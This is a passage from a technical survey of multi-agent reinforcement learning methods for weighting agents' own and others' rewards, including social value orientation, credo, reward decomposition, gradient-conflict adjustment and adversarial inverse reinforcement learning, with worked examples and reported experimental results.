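In the public goods game with 4 coins, a lone defector always ends 4 coins ahead of its partner. At f = 1.5, an agent with g above 1/4 therefore contributes if its partner does, but keeps its coins if its partner keeps, however large g is. Inequity aversion thus turns the dilemma into something like the stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one. It can also lead to bad choices outside the dilemma. At f = 0.5, an agent with g above 3/4 matches a contributing partner, and both end with 2 coins. At f = 3.5, an agent with e above 3/4 won't contribute beside a partner who keeps, even though it would gain 3 coins, because the partner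 would gain 7.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) tests both halves of the formula in games where the benefit of cooperating arrives late. Guilt worked particularly well in public goods problems, and envy in commons problems. Guilt needed many guilty agents, whereas a few envious ones were enough because they punished defectors immediately. When the researchers delayed the guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from telling the agent promptly which action was harmful, which a one-shot payoff table cannot show.

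Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes an agent by the division of rewards it prefers, expressed as an angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, compute the observed angle as

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

and train each agent on rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|, where w sets how much the target matters. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° asks for equal rewards, and at 90° only the others should gain.

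A target of 45° differs from λ = 1 because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. At f = 1.5, the angle is 45° both when the two players contribute (6 coins each) and when both keep (4 each). If one player keeps while the other contributes, the keeper's angle is about 23°. An agent with a 45° target and a large w will therefore contribute when the other player does, but has no reason to contribute when the other player keeps.

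McKee and colleagues tested whether groups do better when their members have different angles. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In HarvestPatch, agents must avoid stripping apple patches bare. In Cleanup, an agent has to leave the orchard to clean a river, or no apples grow. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations (four each at 0°, 45° and 90°) and 80 mixed ones with average angles from 15° to 75°. Equality in the table below runs from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same.

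| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | Equality | Cleanup: total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The typical agent did better in mixed populations than in uniform ones. Median reward was 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup, and both differences were statistically significant. Whether diversity was the cause is less clear. Two thirds of the uniform populations had targets of 0° or 45°, which did badly in either form, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare with the best mixed one. The only average that appears in both groups is 45°, where mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread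 of angles went with slightly higher median reward in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but Cleanup showed no significant effect of this kind.

Credo, the last of these alternatives, gives different weights to different groups of agents. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) divides an agent's concern among itself, its team and the whole system:

Rᵢ = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × system average, with ψ + φ + ω = 1

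When φ = 0, this is the λ form on another scale. A positive φ adds loyalty to teammates, which a single λ cannot express because it applies equally to everyone. An agent with both allies and opponents needs at least this distinction between teammates and other agents.

### Why full sharing can train badly

Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, trained six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two, and compared many settings of credo, the weights an agent puts on its own reward, its team's and the whole system's. The best settings earned up to 33% more than full sharing, where agents weigh only the system's reward. One of them shifted a weight of 0.2 from the system's reward to the agent's own, and four agents picked apples instead of the two that did under full sharing. Rewards were also high when agents put most of the weight on their team and a little on themselves.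 In that case, two of the teams each sent one member to clean the river. Rewards stayed fairly equal across agents in the high-earning settings.

By definition, the best behaviour under a fully shared reward earns the highest possible total, so this result is not an argument against caring about the total. The 33% measures how far the learners fell short of that best. When six agents receive the same reward, each one's reward depends mostly on what the other five did, and an agent that stands idle while the others work still receives the same reward. Researchers call these lazy agents. Willis and colleagues expected them, and tried to avoid them by letting agents master the game alone before adding partners and sharing the reward.

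The uniform 90° populations of McKee and colleagues had a related problem. Their total reward was high, but a few agents collected most of it while the rest did the supporting work. Even when every agent aims to get nothing while the others gain, some agents have to receive the reward. Total reward doesn't show this inequality, which is a reason to also report how the reward is distributed whenever agents share it.

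The best weight for training may therefore be lower than the weight that expresses what the designer wants. Radke's setting of 0.2 for self and 0.8 for the system corresponds to a weight of 0.4 per partner, compared with 1 under full sharing. Total reward also jumped at a weight of 0.4 in the seven-agent game of Willis and colleagues. Two results from similar grid worlds are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest trying intermediate weights and judging each by total reward.

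### When others' rewards are hidden or on another scale

All of these formulas need the other agents' rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, which they consider reasonable among familiar individuals. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, object that agents in the real world seldom have this information. They compared social value orientation with methods that rely only on what each agent can observe, such as rewarding it for curiosity or for influencing others. In Cleanup, the agents with access to others' rewards did clearly better.

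The objection is strongest when agents keep learning after release. A designer who trains in simulation has access to every agent's reward, and the finished policy needs only observations to act. Even then, the simulated rewards have to resemble those of the partners the agent will meet, and if those partners are strangers, someone has to infer their rewards from their behaviour.

Changing one player's units can distort the split into shared and opposed parts, and it also moves the thresholds for λ. If player 2's coins count double at f = 1.5, the weight that player 1 needs in order to contribute falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and player 2's rises to 2/3. With a λ of 0.5 for both, player 1 would contribute and player 2 would not, although the underlying game is symmetrical. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level stays the same when all payoffs are multiplied by one positive number, but rescaling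 only one player's payoffs can change it.

### Several ways to cooperate

Public goods games have one obvious cooperative outcome, but many real settings have several, and the agents disagree about which is best. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) calls these settings bargaining problems.

Suppose two agents must choose the same plan or get nothing. Plan A pays 4 to the first and 1 to the second, and plan B pays 2 to each. Plan A has the larger total, but plan B gives more to the worse-off agent. Tossing a fair coin between them gives the highest product of average payoffs, a criterion that John Nash proposed for bargaining. With λ = 1 both agents choose A, but only because that weight ranks plans by their total payoff. If another company had trained the second agent to favour the worse-off party, the first agent would choose A and the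 second B, and both would get nothing. If instead one plan paid 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the other plan paid the reverse, the totals would be equal and λ = 1 would not select either.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and another game with one clear form of cooperation, the pairs typically cooperated. In bargaining problems, performance fell a little when both agents had learned to maximise the same measure of welfare and a great deal when the measures differed. One algorithm cooperates until it detects defection and then punishes. In one game, it misclassified some of its partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was only following a different standard of fairness.

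To fix this, they gave agents a set of acceptable welfare measures and had them switch when a partner seemed to be following another one. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' sets did not overlap. The drawback is that an agent that accepts either measure ends up with whichever one is favored by a partner that won't switch. These experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, so disagreement about fairness was enough to cause failure even when the agents understood what each other wanted.

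### Fixing the weight or making it an input

A change in payoffs does not by itself require a new weight. If one organisation trains all the agents, their rewards share a unit, and only prices or supplies vary, a fixed weight per partner at or just below 1 expresses the goal in every condition. The weight used in training may still need tuning for each environment. Xiang and colleagues found that the best average angle for a mixed group was 75° in Cleanup and 15° in Harvest, an apple-picking game where nobody has to clean. They selected these values by performance after at most a million training steps, so the values reflect how quickly the agents learned as much as which objective they should have.

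When the relationship between agents can change, λ can be an input to the policy. For example, a warehouse robot may work alongside another company's robot one week and compete with it for contracts the next. In each training episode, the designer draws a value of λ, adds it to the agent's observations, and uses it to compute the reward. In the public goods game at f = 1.5, the agent should learn to contribute when λ exceeds 1/3 and to keep its coins otherwise. An operator can then change the weight without retraining the agent. The agent needs enough practice at every value it may be given, and using a separate weight for each partner multiplies the combinations. Training with random reward-sharing matrices is one way to cover them.

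Someone also has to set λ during use. Leaving it at 1 among strangers is risky, because at f = 1.5 a partner that keeps its coins ends with 7 and leaves the agent with 3. Dropping λ to 0 after the first such round limits the agent's loss to one coin per selfish partner. But the same rule would end cooperation with a partner that had misread f or had a different idea of a fair split.

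## Training on separate reward components

A designer who wants to change how much weight an agent gives to other agents' rewards needs those rewards recorded separately from the agent's own. Many training programs add an agent's own reward to the team's before learning starts. Suppose a warehouse robot can fetch a parcel, which is worth 5 to the robot and nothing to the team, or clear a jammed aisle, which is worth nothing to the robot and 5 to the team. The sum is 5 for both actions. If the designer cuts the weight on the team's reward to 0.2, fetching is still worth 5, but clearing the aisle is worth only 1. A program that learned from the sums has stored 5 for each action, so the designer cannot tell from the stored values which one to reduce.

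Such a program usually stores a critic, a learned estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from a state, or from an action in that state. The Q-values in Coco-Q are a critic in table form, and the methods below use neural networks instead. Training shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated values. As long as everyone's policy stays fixed, the value of "own reward plus λ times team reward" is the value of own reward plus λ times the value of team reward. Separate critics for the two rewards can therefore be combined for any λ, while a critic trained on the sum is valid only for the λ used in training.

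The critics' estimates assume a fixed policy. Changing the weights changes the agent's behavior, so the old estimates of future reward are no longer accurate. They still give a sensible first direction for updating the policy, but the critics then need more training. Most trained agents also act without their critics, using a policy learned under one particular weighting.

### One critic for each reward

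*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) presents the most direct version, DE-MADDPG. Four bodyguard agents escort a VIP through a simulated crowd of ten bystanders. The bodyguards share a team reward that falls as the threat to the VIP rises, and each one separately loses a point whenever it is too close to the VIP or too far away.

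A global critic, common to the four agents, learns from the team reward and takes everyone's observations and actions as input. Each agent also has a local critic, which learns from that agent's own reward and takes only its own observation and action. Each critic moves its estimate towards

its own reward component + γ × (its own estimate for the next step)

and agent i then changes its policy parameters θᵢ in the direction

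∇Q_global + ∇Q_local,i

where ∇ marks the change in θᵢ that raises an estimate fastest.

The main baseline, MADDPG, gives each agent a single critic, which here learns from a weighted sum of the two rewards. Sheikh and Bölöni argue that training on the sum makes learning swing between the two goals, and drift towards one when the reward for the other is rare. A second baseline, DDPG, is a single-agent method. The table gives the average team reward over 1,000 test episodes, where closer to zero is better.

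| Scenario | DDPG | MADDPG | DE-MADDPG | DE-MADDPG with two extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −9.51 | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −10.22 | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 |
| Street | −3.81 | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 |
| Pie in the face | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The extras, which MADDPG lacked, are a second global critic that guards against over-optimistic estimates and a memory that replays surprising experiences more often. In the first three scenarios, separating the critics accounts for roughly 40–60% of the full improvement over MADDPG, and the extras account for the rest. The individual reward also improved, from −1.44 to −0.30 in the shopping mall. But in the simplest scenario, where one unruly bystander approaches the VIP, it got slightly worse without the extras (−0.20 to −0.31).

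If the critics were perfect, separating them would make no difference as long as the weights stayed the same, because the sum of two gradients is the gradient of the sum. The benefit must therefore come from easier estimation. Whether a bodyguard is at the right distance depends on the bodyguard and the VIP, so a local critic can learn this without also tracking the three other bodyguards. Adding the two gradients still sets their relative weight to 1, whatever the scales of the two rewards, although Sheikh and Bölöni count not having to choose a weight as a further advantage.

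### Components found by learning

Sometimes nobody knows in advance what the components are. LOD, the method of Sun and Shi, estimates them from the rewards that agents receive during training. It assumes that the rewards of N agents are mixtures of K components, with K smaller than N:

Rᵢ ≈ wᵢ₁F₁ + … + wᵢₖFₖ, where k = K, no weight is negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1

After each batch of experience, the algorithm holds the components fixed and fits the weights by least squares, then holds the weights fixed and fits the components, with a small penalty on large ones. It blends the new weights with the old so that they change gradually. Each component has its own critic, shared by all the agents, and agent i's policy update uses

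Aᵢ = wᵢ₁A₁ + … + wᵢₖAₖ

where each A on the right is an advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out on that component than its critic had predicted.

The fitted components may differ from the ones the designer has in mind. Suppose three agents receive x, y and the average of the two. The components x and y fit these rewards exactly, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The components 1.5x − 0.5y and 1.5y − 0.5x also fit them exactly, with weights (¾, ¼), (¼, ¾) and (½, ½). Here the penalty on size favours x and y.

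LOD also cannot use the shared part S and the opposed part D as its two components, because the second player's reward, S − D, would need a weight of −1 on D, which LOD does not allow. LOD can still describe two teams with opposed rewards by giving each team its own component, one the negative of the other. The conflict is then in the components, so an operator cannot reduce it by lowering a single weight.

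Sun and Shi compare LOD with one baseline, MAPPO, a standard method with a single shared critic. They report the results as learning curves. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, LOD did better than MAPPO with continuous actions and about the same with discrete ones. In a food-collecting game, LOD learned faster at first, but all methods ended at similar levels. In two simulated warehouses with four robots, LOD did best with two components in one layout and three in the other, so K, the number of components, needs tuning.

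LOD has also been tested on language-model workflows, such as one in which five roles work together to answer a question about a chart. All five receive the same success-or-failure reward, so there are no differences between their rewards to decompose. LOD instead uses an estimate of how much each agent's choice mattered. This estimate is the value of the agents' joint action minus the average value over that agent's alternatives, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Success rates rose faster with LOD than with MAPPO and stayed higher.

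### Keeping the gradients apart

Reward components can also stay separate until the policy update. For example, an agent might have two adjustable parameters. Raising the first makes it pick more apples from a nearly bare patch, and raising the second makes it walk to a full patch more often. Suppose the gradient of the agent's own return is (4, 2) and the gradient of the group's average return is (−2, 1). Raising the second parameter then increases both returns, while raising the first increases the agent's return but lowers the group's average.

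A small step changes a return in proportion to the dot product of the step and that return's gradient. The agent's gradient, (4, 2), and the group's, (−2, 1), conflict because their dot product, 4 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −6, is negative. Adding them gives the step (2, 3), which raises the agent's return by 14 and lowers the group's by 1.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) removes the harmful part of the gradient step. Here, g_own and g_group denote the gradients.

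1. If they don't conflict, step along (1 − β)g_own + βg_group.
2. If they conflict and the agent's return is at or below the group's average, step along g_own − (g_own·g_group / |g_group|²) g_group.
3. If they conflict and the agent is above the average, step along g_group − (g_own·g_group / |g_own|²) g_own.

The subtraction leaves a step perpendicular to the protected gradient, so the corresponding return stays level. PCGrad, an older technique for training one network on several tasks, computes both corrected gradients and averages them.

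| Update | Step | Change in own return | Change in group return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (2, 3) | +14 | −1 |
| Conflict-aware, agent behind | (1.6, 3.2) | +12.8 | 0 |
| Conflict-aware, agent ahead | (−0.8, 1.6) | 0 | +3.2 |
| PCGrad | (0.4, 2.4) | +6.4 | +1.6 |

An agent that is ahead takes less from the bare patch, while one that is behind may still take a little more. Kim and Sycara prove that a small enough step lowers neither the agent's own return nor the average, and that the gap between the two closes if conflicts keep recurring. The first guarantee is weaker than it seems when all agents learn at once, because it doesn't protect an agent from the others' steps. In a pair, if one agent's step raises its own return by 3 and lowers the other's by 1, the average still rises by 1, so the rule allows the step.

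An earlier method, AgA, adjusts the gradient for a different purpose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, work with losses, which are negative rewards, and move the parameters against

ξ_c + κ(ξ + H_c ξ_c)

Here ξ_c is the gradient of the collective loss, ξ collects each agent's gradient of its own loss, and H_c describes how ξ_c changes with the parameters. (The paper writes λ for κ, but that λ is not the weight on others.) With v = H_c ξ_c, the algorithm gives κ the same sign as (ξ_c·v)(ξ·v + |v|²). Near a point where the collective loss has zero gradient, this sign turns the step towards the point if it is stable and away from it if it isn't. AgA does not check for conflict. Where the collective loss has no curvature, the last term is zero and AgA uses a weighted sum of the two gradients.

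Li and colleagues first tested AgA on a two-player public goods game with a multiplication factor of 1.5, in which each player chooses how much of one coin to contribute. The players' combined payoff can be at most 3. AgA reached 2.90, training on the combined payoff alone reached 2.81, and selfish training reached 2.32. Fully trained selfish players would contribute nothing and end with a combined payoff of 2, so the 100 training steps were too few for them to finish, and the results partly reflect how fast each method learns. An AgA step took 2.7 times as long as a selfish one, but AgA needed about a third as many steps.

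In Cleanup, AgA's total reward was 105, about 56% higher than that of the next best method, and AgA also did best in Harvest. Each of these results is an average of three runs. The largest test was a StarCraft II battle in which ten units, each rewarded for the damage it does, fight eleven enemies controlled by the game's built-in bot. AgA's units won 92.6% of the time.

Two details make it hard to tell what produced these gains. For Cleanup and Harvest, the paper describes adding an equal-sharing term to the collective objective, but only for Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA) and one baseline. The best setting was also κ = 100, which, surprisingly for a method described as altruistic, gives the individual gradient a hundred times the weight of the plain collective one.

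AgA did less well in Kim and Sycara's comparison, where it struggled to learn Cleanup. Kim and Sycara changed three games to make fairness harder. In Unfair Coins, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is in that other agent's colour, and 15 of every 16 coins are green. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents always start closer to the apples. The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal returns.

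| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group return only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| Kim and Sycara | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Their method also had the highest return for the worst-off agent in all three games, and in Cleanup its average return was comparable to that of agents trained on the group's return alone. In Unfair Coins, equality lowers the total return because the green agent has to give up coins that would have added more to it. The plain weighted sum already produces much of the gain in equality in Unfair Coins and Cleanup, and with only four runs per method, the remaining difference in Cleanup could be noise. The weight β also needed a different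 value in each game (0.5, 0.7 and 0.8).

### Good performance is not evidence of transfer

None of these four methods was tested on a type of interaction absent from its training. Sheikh and Bölöni came closest to varying the setting by training a single set of policies on all four escort scenarios, but they tested it on those same scenarios, which are all cooperative. Sun and Shi tested only cooperative tasks and left competitive and mixed ones to future work. The other two methods were each tested on the mixed-motive games they were trained on. The StarCraft II battle pits the learners against a bot, but the bot was present throughout training, and the ten learners never fought one another.

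The evidence therefore shows how fast, how well and how evenly agents learn in a given setting, but not whether their objectives transfer to other settings. Separate components ought to help with transfer because a designer can reweight them, but none of the four papers tests the effect of reweighting a trained agent's components.

### How the separation fails

One component can dominate the others because of its scale. If the apple-picking agent's own reward counted ten times as much, its gradient would be (40, 20) and plain addition would give (38, 21), close to the selfish direction. The conflict-aware step for an agent that is ahead would still be (−0.8, 1.6), since only the direction of the protected gradient matters. But the rule also depends on which agent is ahead, and an agent whose points count tenfold will appear to be ahead when it isn't. In LOD's least-squares fit, an agent with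 rewards ten times as large has a hundred times the influence. When one component dominates, changing a component's weight hardly changes the update. Logging the size of each component's gradient reveals the problem early.

A component can also collapse to a constant. If all agents always receive the same reward, LOD's best fit with two components puts all the weight on one and sets the other to zero, because a second copy would increase the size penalty. Critics for an agent's own reward and its partner's reward will be identical if the two rewards never differ in training, as in a game where all rewards are shared. A designer can look for critics whose estimates barely vary between states, or always rise and fall together. Penalties that force components to differ are one possible remedy.

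The third failure appears with new partners. In the last-charger example, a critic for robot B that learned alongside a helpful robot A will predict a return of 8 for letting any partner charge, even one that then wanders off and leaves B with −1. DE-MADDPG's global critic takes the partners' current actions as input, but its learning target is computed as if they will keep following their training policies. Comparing predicted with actual returns separately for each component and each group of partners would reveal the error, which an average over all partners could hide.

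### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, postpone the combination even further. Their method, PRISM, trains a language model to follow one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that imitates answers failing on any of them. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. PRISM combines the policies' logits:

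z = α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N − c·z_neg, where the α's add up to 1 + c

An operator can change these weights after training. In a tool-use test with rewards for correctness, format and length, Liang and colleagues raised one weight at a time to 0.55 and left the other two at 0.25. Each time, the matching measure was the highest of the three settings. On science questions, PRISM scored 62.7 against 45.0 for the best reward-mixing method with one small model, but only 69.3 against 68.7 with another. (For a third model the paper reports a lead of 8 points, but its own component scores imply less than 3.)

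These are single models whose rewards depend only on their own output, but the idea carries over exactly to the two-player public goods game with 4 coins each. The calculation starts from a policy that contributes half the time and assumes, as PRISM does, that each reward shifts the log-odds of contributing by η times the change in that reward. At f = 1.5, the log-odds are −η for the policy trained on the agent's own coins and +3η for the policy trained on the other player's coins. Combining them with weights 1 and λ gives η(3λ − 1), which favours contributing when λ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for the weighted objective.

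This works because the effect of contributing doesn't depend on what the other player does. In a stag hunt the effect does depend on the other player's action, so each policy would have to take information about the partner as an input or be trained again for every new partner.

Long games add a second difficulty because each policy chooses actions as if it will also control the following steps. In Cleanup, a policy for the agent's own reward might head left to the apples while one for the group's reward heads right to the river, and a mixture of the two could leave the agent moving back and forth between them. PRISM reduces this problem by training its policies on text that the mixture generates. Without that step, its tool-use accuracy fell from 53.5% to 52.5%. A game-playing version would need to train on games played by the mixture, across the whole range of weights an operator might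 choose.

The negative policy would also need a new definition. It steers the agent away from outcomes in which any reward is low, which makes sense when the rewards are correctness and format. If the rewards are the returns of two opponents in a zero-sum game, a win for one means a low return for the other, so the negative policy would push the agent away from winning.

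## Learning a reward from behaviour that survives a change of setting

The training methods described so far need a reward signal for every agent. A designer who wants a robot to copy an experienced driver, or to predict another company's robot, may have only a record of what that driver or robot did. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain such a record. Many different rewards usually explain the same record, and some lead to bad behaviour when the setting changes.

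### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a designer gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over an episode that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
= −Φ(s₀) + [γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …
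= −Φ(s₀)

No policy can affect the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one stays the best. This requires the potentials to be bounded and the end of an episode to count as a state with potential zero. Adding reward in this way is called potential-based shaping, and engineers often do it on purpose to speed up learning. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it is the only kind of addition guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged when the environment's dynamics are unknown.

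Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when the exact probability of every action is known. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result for agents that choose better actions more often, with some randomness. For any choice of values for each state at each time step, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. Actions that the demonstrators never take add further ambiguity. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes all the rewards that fit a team with a single shared reward, and these can include a penalty of any size on such actions.

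Shaping does no harm if the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, but it causes trouble when a learner attaches the term to the action instead. Suppose a robot stands at a junction where the left corridor leads to a charger worth 10 and the right one to an empty corner worth 0, and the episode ends at either. With γ = 0.9, the junction is worth 9. If the potentials are these three values, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going left and 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for going right. At the charger it is 10 − 10 = 0, the same as at the corner. A learner that stores these numbers by state and action can explain the robot's behaviour perfectly, but its reward no longer favours the charger. If someone swaps the corridors, a robot trained on that reward will still go left, into the empty corner.

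*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, gives a definition that rules out this failure. A reward is disentangled from the dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every transition rule in a set 𝒯. The action-based reward meets this definition if 𝒯 contains only the original corridors, but not if 𝒯 also contains the swapped ones. A reward of 10 at the charger and 0 elsewhere meets it in both cases.

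### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether a move came from the demonstrator or the policy.

1. Run the current policy and collect its moves.
2. Train the discriminator to tell them from the demonstrator's moves. Its output has the fixed form D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π(a | s) is the policy's known probability of the action and f is a learned function.
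3. Reward the policy with log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s).
4. Update the policy and repeat.

Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 80% of the time in some state, and the policy takes it 20% of the time. The best possible discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8, which requires exp(f) = 0.8. Once the policy also takes the action 80% of the time, the output drops to one half, but exp(f) is still 0.8. GAIL, an earlier imitation method, has no separate f term in its discriminator, so when the output reaches one half everywhere, there is no reward left to extract.

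At that point, f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probabilities. For a robot that goes right at the junction about once in 8,100 visits, f is roughly 0 for left and −9 for right, which is the action-based reward that failed when the corridors changed. Fu and colleagues therefore split f:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is the reward to keep, and h absorbs the shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot reward going left in itself, so the model can fit the robot's choices only by making the charger more valuable than the corner. If g could also depend on the action, it could encode the entire preference for going left while h stayed at zero. Fu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers the value of each state, both up to a constant.

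A reward of the form g(s) depends only on the state, so it cannot penalize the energy used by each action, and this restriction can lower performance. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892 with no change of environment, compared with 1,840 for a version that could use actions. The difference was small in three other tasks.

### From a moved wall to a changed body

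The original experiments tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In a small maze, an agent learned to go round a wall on the left, and the researchers then moved the wall so that the agent could only pass on the right. Only agents trained on a state-only reward learned by AIRL consistently reached the goal. Agents trained on rewards that depended on actions went back along the old path, which was now blocked.

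In the second test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. The researchers then disabled and shrank its two front legs, so it needed a different gait. An ant trained on the learned state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 316, and transferring the policy learned by GAIL gave −59. The learned reward captured the goal of moving forwards, but training on it gave less than half the score of training on the true reward.

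Other researchers later had trouble reproducing this kind of transfer. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trace much of the trouble to the algorithm that updates the policy. Many teams had switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), which adds a bonus for acting randomly. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bonus leaves an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the original dynamics. The proof assumes that the demonstrator maximised only reward. If the demonstrator valued randomness as much as the learner does, the term would cancel.

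To fix this, they learn the reward with PPO, a standard algorithm that they use without this bonus, and switch to SAC only for training in the new environment. They tried five transfers, three between mazes and two from the normal ant to a modified one, with either disabled front legs or legs twice as long. In all five, this combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. Yet SAC had produced closer imitation in the original environments, so close imitation is a poor guide to whether a reward will transfer.

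Zhang and colleagues also revise the condition on the environment. The original proof requires every pair of states to be linked, meaning that some state can lead to either of them in one step, or that a chain of such links joins them. They give a counterexample with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the outer two are traps. All three are linked through the middle state, but the learned reward can be wrong by a different amount in each trap. They propose instead that

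rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In words, there must not be two separate regions that the demonstrator can enter but never leave.

The demonstrator's actions must also affect which states it reaches, in enough different ways to separate the states' rewards. Suppose there are two states, and a coin toss decides the next one whatever the demonstrator does. Both earlier conditions hold, but we can't tell from its behaviour which state it prefers.

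### Learning a reward for each of several agents

With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so an inverse method needs an assumption about how the agents respond to one another. For their method, MA-AIRL, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) introduce the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agents take turns revising their actions. Given the others' current actions, each agent picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's payoff to the agent. Over many rounds, the frequency of each joint action converges, and these frequencies are the equilibrium.

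In the earlier stag hunt (4 each for a shared stag, 0 for hunting it alone, 3 for a hare), a hunter whose partner hunts stag does the same with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or about 73%. If the partner hunts hares, the probability of hunting stag is about 5%. If the hunters keep revising their choices by this rule, both hunt stag 11% of the time, both hunt hares 81% of the time, and they choose differently 8% of the time. In a Markov game, the payoff in this rule is replaced by the long-run value of each joint action, which is calculated backwards from the last time step in MA-AIRL's theory.

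Such joint frequencies seldom have a usable formula in larger games. MA-AIRL therefore maximises a pseudolikelihood, the product of each agent's probability given what the others did. When both hunters choose the stag, this is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 0.53, while the true frequency is 0.11. Yu and colleagues prove that maximising the pseudolikelihood still leads to the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood, given enough demonstrations from agents in this kind of equilibrium.

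The product has one factor per agent, so the problem separates by agent, and each agent i gets its own discriminator with its own gᵢ and hᵢ. The method does not specify whether the agents are partners or rivals. The shaping ambiguity remains, because adding a potential-based shaping term to one or more agents' rewards leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged.

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrated episodes of 50 steps each. Two of the tasks were cooperative: in one, three agents covered three landmarks, and in the other, a speaker guided a listener to a landmark. The rewards that MA-AIRL learned correlated much more strongly with the true rewards than those learned by MA-GAIL, a multi-agent version of GAIL. MA-GAIL's linear correlations with the true rewards were 0.56 and 0.61. MA-AIRL's rewards also correlated strongly between agents,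 although the researchers had not specified that the agents shared a goal.

In the competitive task, one agent tries to reach a target while an adversary, which does not know where the target is, tries to keep the agent away.

| Correlation with the true reward | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, agent | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Linear, adversary | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Rank, agent | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Rank, adversary | 0.65 | 0.91 |

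A linear correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in the true reward. Yu and colleagues measured the correlations in the environments where the demonstrators had played, and did not retrain agents on the learned rewards in a changed environment. MA-AIRL also lacks the state-only restriction that AIRL's transfer relied on, because it lets gᵢ depend on the agent's action.

### What one equilibrium leaves open

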